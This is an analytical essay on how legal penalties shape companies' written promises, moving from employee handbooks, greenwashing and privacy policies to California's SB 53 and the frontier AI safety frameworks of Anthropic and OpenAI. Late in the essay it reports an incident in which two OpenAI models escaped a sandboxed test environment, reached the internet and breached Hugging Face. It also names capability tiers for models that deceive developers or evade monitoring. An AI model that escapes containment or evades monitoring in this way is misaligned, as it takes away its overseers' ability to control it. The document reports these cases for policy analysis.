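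Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, compared this implied-contract rule with two others, which stop employers from firing people in bad faith or for reasons that offend public policy. The implied-contract rule reduced employment by roughly 0.8% to 1.7%, while the other two had no robust effect on jobs or wages. This is surprising because the implied-contract rule was the only one employers could escape by adding a paragraph of text. That paragraph may not have been enough, since spoken assurances and past practice could also create a contract. Employers may also have overestimated the danger. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger argued in 1992 that personnel and legal journals had exaggerated the threat of wrongful-discharge suits. If so, the effect of a penalty depends partly on what companies' advisers tell them about it.

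### Environmental claims in Canada

The Pathways Alliance, a group of six companies that produce most of the oil from Canada's oil sands, said publicly that it was working towards net-zero emissions from its operations by 2050, largely by capturing carbon dioxide and burying it. In June 2024, as Bill C-59 became law, the group deleted everything from its website and social media accounts. It blamed uncertainty about the new law and said it did not doubt its claims. The Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers also cut back what it published online.

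Canada already banned misleading advertising when Bill C-59 amended the Competition Act to make companies prove their claims about the environmental benefits of their business activities. They had to show adequate evidence, gathered by an "internationally recognized methodology". A court or tribunal could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or three times the benefit the company had gained, whichever was greater. If nobody could reasonably work out the benefit, the limit was 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, or C$1.5 billion for a company with revenue of C$50 billion. From June 2025, private parties could ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring their own cases.

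After June 2024, the public could read almost nothing of what Pathways had said it would do. But the companies had not committed to building their carbon-capture network before the law, and they still hadn't by the end of 2025, because they were negotiating over how much of the cost governments would cover. Losing those public statements therefore doesn't seem to have reduced carbon capture.

In April 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, saying that its method may not have measured the total properly. It also declined to publish some climate measures, citing the Competition Act. If loans that did little for the environment had counted toward the target, dropping it removed a misleading number, but the measures the bank withheld might have helped outsiders judge its record. A month later, CPP Investments, which invests Canadians' public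 pensions, gave up its commitment to reach net zero by 2050 and mentioned legal developments.

Other pressures on banks and investors make it hard to measure the effect of Bill C-59. America's largest banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, an international climate group, in December 2024 and January 2025, although the Canadian advertising law gave most of them little reason to. Canada's largest banks followed within weeks. Some Canadian institutions might therefore have dropped their targets in 2025 even without the law, and may have used it as a convenient explanation. The abrupt deletions of June 2024 are better evidence of the law's effect, because they coincided with it and came before the wider retreat.

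The Canadian government came to agree with some of the companies' complaints. In its November 2025 budget, it argued that the rules were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. If so, the penalty had reduced what companies did as well as what they said, but the government also wanted more investment in oil and gas, which gave it a reason to believe this. Bill C-15, which it introduced that month, removes the requirement for an internationally recognised method and the right of private parties to bring these cases. It keeps the requirement for adequate evidence, so companies would still need to support any claim they restored.

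Nobody appears to have counted how many of the deleted claims companies have restored. A smaller penalty might not lead companies to restore them all, since reviving a promise invites questions about why it was removed. Some of the claims may also have been less useful to the companies by then, as customers and investors became less interested in climate targets.

Companies in Canada had less reason to soften their claims than American employers did. In its June 2025 guidelines, the Competition Bureau tells companies to avoid vague environmental claims and to have a concrete plan with interim targets before making claims about the future. An oil company that changed "we will reach net zero" to "we aspire to reach net zero" might still have to produce the plan. A looser promise can be enough to avoid a penalty when the law punishes only broken promises, but it offers little protection under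 a law against unsupported claims, where publishing nothing is safer.

### Privacy promises on American websites

No general federal law specifies what most American websites must promise about personal data, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a company to have deceived its customers if it breaks its own published privacy promise. The FTC brought its first such case against an internet company, the web-hosting service GeoCities, in 1998.

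Privacy promises became more common despite this threat. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (1998) reported that only 14% of the commercial websites it surveyed told visitors anything about how they used personal information. Two years later, a second FTC survey found that 88% did. The commission was also threatening to ask Congress for a privacy law, which gave companies a reason to promise something. Only 20% of the sites in the later survey covered all four topics the commission considered basic: notice, choice, access and security.

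The threat of a penalty may instead have shaped what companies promised. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised customers that it would never share their information. When it failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued it that July. At the end of August, Amazon replaced its privacy notice. The old version had let customers ask by email that Amazon never sell their information. Under the new version, if Amazon sold part of its business, customer information would generally be among the assets transferred. Amazon may have had other reasons for the change, but privacy policies now commonly include a similar clause. The clause is quite clear, but it gives customers less than a promise never to share their data.

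More often, companies use words that leave room for several practices. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) analysed 15 privacy policies and sorted the vague terms. Some, such as "as necessary", made a practice conditional without stating the condition. Others generalised ("typically"), expressed possibility ("may") or left a quantity open ("some"). They asked people to compare statements containing these terms, then used the answers to rank the terms by vagueness and estimate the effect of combining them. A policy stating that a company "may share some information as necessary" permits almost anything from sharing none of it to sharing all of it.

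Bhatia and colleagues also asked people whether they would share their data in imaginary situations, and found that vaguer statements made them less willing. So softening a promise can make people trust a company less, as Grossman's argument about sceptical buyers predicts. This applies only to people who read the statement. The study showed it to participants, but most visitors to a website never open its privacy policy.

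This doesn't show that the FTC made policies vaguer, because the study didn't compare them with policies that faced no penalty. Companies also have innocent reasons to write "may". A shop might give a customer's address to a courier only if the customer orders something, and a global company's policy has to cover many products.

By contrast, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, also prescribes what companies must disclose, including what data they collect and why. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of policies from 6,278 websites. The later ones were considerably longer, covered more of a company's practices and were more specific on average, though some covered more topics but became less specific about them. A requirement to address a topic therefore stops companies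 from deleting it, but some still describe it more vaguely.

The FTC's penalties are also mild for a first offence. It usually can't fine a company for breaking a privacy promise, so it obtains an order telling the company how to behave and can seek fines if the company breaches the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching a 2012 order. A company without such an order risks legal bills, bad publicity and years of supervision. For many companies, those risks may be too small to justify deleting a promise that customers like, but large enough to have a lawyer check its wording.

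### Lawsuits over company forecasts

Economists have better evidence on forecasts of sales and profits, because they can count the forecasts and compare companies facing different legal risks. Shareholders may sue an American company that publishes an optimistic forecast and then falls short of it, and some evidence suggests that this risk leads companies to forecast less. In 1995, Congress gave companies more protection from these lawsuits if they attached "meaningful cautionary statements" to their forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, found that high-technology firms then issued more forecasts, especially the firms most at risk of being sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures.

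But a company can also face a lawsuit for hiding bad news, and publishing it early may limit the damage. Skinner (1994) argued that this gives managers a reason to warn investors before the official results, in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*. He found that companies tended to announce good news as a number or range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a general statement about the current quarter. So the risk of a lawsuit may have led managers to disclose more bad news, but not to be precise about it.

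Several later studies used court rulings that changed the legal risk for some companies and not others. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* that American securities law didn't cover shares bought on foreign exchanges, which reduced the damages that foreign companies listed in the United States could face. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) found that those companies then made fewer voluntary disclosures. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about a 1999 ruling that made shareholder suits harder to win in several western states. In both cases companies disclosed less when the threat of lawsuits weakened, the reverse of what happened after 1995.

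Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies published more forecasts in response to state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. The results therefore depend on what kind of lawsuit becomes easier or harder. Some lawsuits punish silence about bad news as well as false optimism, so a company may reduce its risk by disclosing more. But a company can usually avoid a penalty for breaking a safety promise by not making the promise. The research on forecasts would apply more closely to AI developers if a law also required them to report dangerous test results and punished them for hiding the results.

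Cautionary statements can also be informative. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) examined the risk warnings that companies included in their annual reports before the government required them. Companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated the text more from year to year, and used more readable language. The law protected companies only if their warnings were meaningful, which gave them a reason to be informative. New Jersey's judges required only a clear statement that the manual contained no promises, so employers had no reason to tell workers more.

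### Which changes lower conduct as well as words

Whether the public loses anything when a company deletes a promise depends on whether the company was keeping it, and why. Suppose three companies each promise to run ten safety tests. The first never intended to run any, so deleting its promise only removes a false impression. The second would run all ten for its own reasons and still does after the deletion, although outsiders find it harder to check. The third runs the tests only because it promised to, so it is likely to stop. Pathways' claims may have been close to the first case, since its companies had not decided to build what they were advertising. Hoffmann-La Roche looks more like the second, because it followed its manual while believing it was free not to.

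A disclaimer keeps the promise but removes its legal force. Hoffmann-La Roche's managers had a procedure to follow whether or not a court could enforce it, and workers could still complain when a manager ignored it. So I would expect adding a disclaimer to worsen an employer's conduct less than deleting the promise would, at least at first. Disclaimers matter most when keeping the promise suddenly becomes expensive, for example when a company wants to dismiss many people quickly. None of the handbook studies compared how often employers fired people before and after adding a disclaimer, so I am inferring this from how the procedures worked.

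Softer verbs seem more likely to worsen conduct without anyone noticing, because they change employees' instructions. An engineer whose company's policy is that it "will" run a test before release can object when a manager wants to skip it. If the company "may" run the test, skipping it is consistent with the policy, and the engineer has to persuade the manager on the merits each time. The company also keeps more of the credit than if it had deleted the promise, like the firm in the earlier model that worded its promise loosely.

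*Toussaint* shows how small the change in wording can be. The judges distinguished a promise to fire someone only for good cause from a promise to employ them as long as their work is satisfactory, though a worker might well think the two offered the same protection. If a worker with the first promise sues, a jury decides whether the company had good cause. Under the second, the company may fire anyone whose work honestly dissatisfies it, and the jury can decide only whether the dissatisfaction was genuine. The judges refused to let the company alone decide what counted as good cause, because the promise would then have been illusory.

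## What developers put in writing once California could fine them for it

Under California's SB 53, AI developers write the promises that the state can hold them to and decide when to change them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a new safety document to comply with the law, while keeping their older policies separate.

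### What the law punishes

"Large frontier developers" must publish a safety framework. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that only a few models had then passed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but expected other major companies to pass it soon.

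The law, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to describe how they "approach" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that only their own staff use. The law sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own. A company could probably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them, but it must follow whatever it writes.

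The framework must address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

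California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't excuse the failure itself on those grounds. Suppose a framework promises ten tests, and staff skip two because they honestly believe newer tests have replaced them. If the company announced that it ran all ten, it can plead good faith for the announcement, but not for skipping the two tests.

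A developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would be only a mild obstacle for the firm in the earlier model, which lowered its promise without penalty once it learned its costs. The firm would have to justify the change publicly, but it could do so after making it.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the fine, so a watchdog group that spots a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act. Employees can see whether a company followed its own procedures, but outsiders rarely can. If staff who manage the risk of serious incidents report a breach, the law forbids the developer to retaliate against them. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see them.

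### How much a breach could cost

The bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine to $1 million per violation, dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, added the good-faith exception, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

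Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the largest fine for one violation, in about 11 minutes, and the original $10 million in just under two hours. A week's revenue is about $900 million. If postponing a release by a week cost the company 1% of that, the delay would cost nine times the largest fine.

The law doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that released a model without a promised safeguard and added it 30 days later might have committed one violation or thirty. Even thirty would cost at most $30 million, which is less than six hours of revenue. A court case could hurt the company more than the fine by exposing internal documents and embarrassing it in front of customers and governments.

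The European Union can fine developers much more. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion could be fined up to $1.4 billion.

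A company also has less freedom in Europe to lower its promises. Under the Code, signatories commit to setting "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk they identify, according to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025 but must still meet the duties in the Act. In the two-player race described at the start, by contrast, a player who refused to sign escaped punishment.

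### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic said the framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the rules.

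In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning commitments as their models improved or competition grew. The law gives that protection to the compliance document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published about two months later, no longer contained the company's promise to pause.

Anthropic could have withdrawn the promise even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its compliance document, provided it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both anyway. Keeping the two documents separate did remove the risk of a fine for breaking the promise while it was in force.

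Anthropic's July 2026 summary shows that its compliance framework covers some risks that its voluntary policy doesn't. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in areas such as AI development. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation.

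Manipulation is the most informative of these. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it, but the EU Code names it as a risk that signatories have to assess. Anthropic's December announcement didn't list it, but the July summary did. Anthropic may have just left it out of the announcement, but more likely it added the topic because of the Code. If so, the threat of a fine led Anthropic to promise more, because the rules specified the topic.

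The voluntary policy promises more in other ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its systems and having outsiders review them, and it has a section on choosing the reviewers and giving them access. California's legislators had removed independent audits from their bill, and Anthropic made its promise of outside review in a document that it doesn't treat as subject to the fine.

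### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI went into 2026 with only its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. In early February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

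The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

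OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It was therefore both interpreting the promise and deciding whether the facts met that interpretation. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

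OpenAI wrote the disputed passage five months before SB 53 became law, so it probably didn't choose the wording to avoid this fine. The ambiguity became useful to OpenAI later, because the Attorney General would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards. A company's lawyers could also learn from the episode that specific promises are easier to challenge. The watchdog had a case only because the framework tied a particular safeguard to a particular level of risk, and there would have been little to argue about if OpenAI had promised "appropriate" safeguards.

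A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As of October 2026, the office doesn't appear to have announced a case against any developer under SB 53.

### Which document bound OpenAI before May

From 1 January, OpenAI needed a published framework that met the law. This was probably the Preparedness Framework, but that is inferred, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly named it as its legal framework at the time. The Midas Project and Nolan's article both treated it as legally binding. If the law applied to a different document, OpenAI could have ended the argument by saying so. Instead, it argued about what the Preparedness Framework required and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

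That changed on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designated this document as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it has to keep under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. If the Preparedness Framework was its framework under California's law until then, OpenAI moved its more demanding promises outside the scope of the fine less than four months after a watchdog accused it of breaking one.

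### The paired documents side by side

The table compares what the two companies wrote on the same subjects. The column for OpenAI's voluntary document describes the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Voluntary document | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation |
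| OpenAI: size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI: highest cyber level | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target | "Tier 3": almost the same wording |
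| OpenAI: developing a model at that level | Will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | No stated duty to halt; the model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI: releasing a risky model | Not until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Not unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |
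| OpenAI: if a rival releases a risky model | May adjust its own safeguards, under conditions | No such clause |
| OpenAI: manipulation | Not among the risks it tracks | Covered, with no tiers |
| OpenAI: loss of control | Thresholds for AI that improves itself; other forms under study | Three tiers covering autonomy and deception, mostly "exploratory" |

OpenAI copied the definition of its most dangerous cyber capability from its Preparedness Framework into its compliance document, but omitted the rule that reaching that level is enough to require a halt. Under the compliance document, the company makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier, then weighs the tier along with its safeguards to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader might infer that OpenAI won't continue developing a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, but it would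 be hard to show that OpenAI had broken that promise, because it depends on OpenAI's own finding.

The compliance document also has no counterpart to the clause that caused the trouble in February. It does not tie safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour to the "High" level for cybersecurity, or to any equivalent level. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, suited to a model's capability and how the company releases it. If OpenAI released another model with the abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project would have no specific sentence in the compliance document to cite.

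OpenAI's framework uses "will" mostly in sentences about paperwork. OpenAI will assess the framework every 12 months, consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and draft a remediation plan if it finds that it isn't following the EU Code. For much of the testing, the framework uses "may". OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations between full ones. SB 53 requires a framework to cover outside assessment, and the sentence about external experts addresses this, but OpenAI could not breach it whether or not it consulted anyone. xAI's "may utilize" has the same problem.

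Most of the document describes what OpenAI does, in the present tense, which isn't necessarily weaker than "will". If OpenAI writes that models undergo evaluations before deployment and then releases one without evaluating it, the Attorney General could argue that it has failed to comply with its framework. Descriptions of the past are weaker. OpenAI writes that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, but that doesn't commit it to doing so again.

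In some respects the compliance document is more demanding than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It applies to much smaller disasters because of California's definition. It omits the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous. It includes tiers for models that evade monitoring, such as a model that can hide flaws in software well enough that expert reviewers miss them. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

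But OpenAI gives no thresholds for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Even if that is true, the document covers the topic without promising much, as some privacy policies did after Europe prescribed their contents.

The document is also only a summary of what OpenAI must submit to the EU's AI Office, which can impose the larger fine. The full version may contain firmer promises that the public can't read, so comparing the public texts may understate what OpenAI has promised in Europe.

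### The dispute over "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), several AI safety experts said the models seemed to have reached the "Critical" level. The article noted that OpenAI's policy was to halt development at that level.

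Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he saw how OpenAI could dispute that. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the ones in this attack qualified. OpenAI might argue that a model first has to show it can take deep control of a computer's operating system. When asked whether the models met the threshold, OpenAI didn't answer directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

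In February, Nolan reported the claim that OpenAI's safety commitments were now legally binding in California. OpenAI then published its compliance document, and in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. If the Preparedness Framework had still been the legally binding document, OpenAI would have risked a fine by continuing to develop a "Critical" model, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to decide what "all severity levels" meant.

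Under the newer document, OpenAI could have conceded that both models were in Tier 3 and kept developing them, as long as it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It is also unclear how far the document applies to the unreleased model, since OpenAI wrote that its processes cover internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. The escape itself would not clearly have been a breach either. OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) with restricted access to outside networks by default, which could be accurate even though the models got out.

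SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. While narrowing the bill, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and nobody appears to have died or been injured. OpenAI's duty to report would therefore probably have depended on whether the models had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

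None of this shows whether OpenAI stopped working on these models or whether it was right to continue. Its reputation and its own view of the danger still gave it reasons to follow the Preparedness Framework. The new document changed only what California could do if OpenAI didn't.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers also had frameworks before the law. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison used Meta's version from July of that year, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from 22 September, a week before Newsom signed the bill.

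According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these three companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute nevertheless judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute advocates stricter rules and might be expected to say this, but each of these features would also make a breach easier to prove.

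So the fine didn't lead developers to write less. This fits the evidence from privacy policies, which became longer once European law prescribed what they had to cover. It doesn't fit the evidence from Canada, where oil companies deleted their climate claims, but those companies could choose to publish nothing about the climate, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish something.

### Other reasons to write a second document

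A developer might want a separate compliance document even if nobody could fine it. SB 53 covers incidents that kill more than 50 people, while OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is about thousands of deaths, so OpenAI would have had to rewrite it to fit the law. The EU rules have a lower computing-power threshold than California's and include manipulation, and a different subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, is responsible for complying with them. Anthropic also mentions New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models. A single document that uses several governments' definitions is a sensible way to address these requirements.

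These reasons explain the new definitions, the added risks and the detailed procedures for updating the text, but they only partly explain why the duty to halt is missing. Under the EU Code, signatories should continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and OpenAI's wording may simply follow the Code. OpenAI also describes its document as meeting "baseline" legal requirements, and neither set of rules requires a company to halt at a fixed level of capability. But neither prevents a company from promising to do so, and OpenAI chose not to carry over a promise it had already made for the same capability.

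Lawyers' caution is harder to separate from the effect of the fine, because a fine changes what companies write mainly through their lawyers. OpenAI's legal department, for example, oversees updates to its compliance document. Whether the maximum fine was $1 million or $10 million, a cautious lawyer would remove a promise that could end up in court, and would also consider Europe's larger fines. American employers received similar advice in the 1980s from lawyers and personnel experts, who may have overstated the danger of lawsuits.

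This may be why such a small fine seems to have had an effect. In the earlier model, the firm had only one promise and would have lost credit by lowering it, so it did so only when the forfeit was fairly large. A firm with two documents doesn't face that trade-off. Suppose the firm in the example promises 10 in a voluntary document, and 1 in a compliance document with a forfeit of 13. If people believe the voluntary promise, the firm earns credit of 12.6, spends 1 on average keeping the smaller promise, and gains 11.6. With a single document and the same forfeit, it promised 4 and gained 4. The safety it delivers falls from 4 to 1. The second document costs little to write, so even a small fine could make it worthwhile.

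If people are sceptical, the voluntary promise earns the firm nothing, and it does best to put its promise of 4 in the compliance document. Real developers fall somewhere in between, and their compliance documents contain much more than the minimum. The example also leaves out any safety the firm delivers because it cares about the voluntary promise for its own sake. Still, it suggests that a developer benefits from separating its documents only to the extent that people praise the voluntary one without asking what happens if the developer breaks it.

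### How far a voluntary document escapes the law

A developer may still be liable for what it writes in a voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in any document. If a developer decided to ignore its voluntary policy but left it on its website, the Attorney General could argue that the company was misleading the public. It would be harder to penalize a company for a promise it made sincerely and later broke, because the promise wasn't false when made, and the good-faith exception would also help the company.

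This rule could itself lead companies to say less. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on a forum about AI safety, thought companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk because a court might find their statements misleading. The summary's writer answered that the law also requires companies to publish frameworks and risk assessments. The reader replied that it doesn't require interviews or blog posts, so companies might still say less in those. They could also say less in voluntary safety policies, which they can withdraw at any time.

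A company also may not be able to decide which of its documents the law applies to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that a developer with two such documents has to comply with both. The developer would presumably reply that the law requires one framework, which it has published. No court appears to have considered the question. If the Attorney General won, developers could no longer avoid the fine by keeping two documents. They would then have the same reason to soften their voluntary policies as OpenAI had to leave its halting promise out of the compliance document.

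## Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance document, so a fine was never the main threat behind the policy. If the company trained or released a dangerous model without the safeguards it had promised, its reputation would suffer. If it kept its word but the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop work until they were. That halt acted like a penalty for late safeguards, and it could have cost Anthropic far more than the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. In February 2026 the company removed most of this promise, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, publicly explained why.

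### The promise and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), that a model at each level would need. Anthropic said it would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

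*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic always had an escape clause and widened it over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate.

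Anthropic also loosened the policy in smaller steps. In October 2024 it stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model was near a threshold. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that it no longer had to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats ASL-3 addresses didn't depend on a few employees stealing weights, and Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic to guard against employees with authorised access in the time available. Both may be right, but Anthropic still lowered the standard in the same month it put ASL-3 into effect.

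### What replaced it

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Pause if the safeguards for a capability threshold aren't ready, subject to the escape clause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every rival with a similar model has strong safeguards |
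| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people with basic training | The same safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Expected at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No commitment at this level |
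| Reporting on risk | Reports on whether models and safeguards meet the standard | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for higher safety levels | A roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must say how it compared them and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must then approve the report. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when the report covers a very advanced model and the public version omits important information.

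The remaining promise to delay covers few situations, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met. It applies to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic first defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For the promise to apply, Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that its model is safe. If Anthropic is ahead, it can stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant.

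The company has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but outsiders would struggle to show that it had failed to consider a pause. Later that month it made the policy stricter by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams, while the new wording covers a model that can replace one of the world's few leading specialists. A model that helps such a team a great deal but can't replace the specialist could have met the old threshold but wouldn't meet the new one. But the new threshold covers somewhat smaller disasters, so it isn't weaker in every respect.

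### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the company as well as a job there. But some of what he wrote is unflattering to Anthropic, which makes those parts easier to believe.

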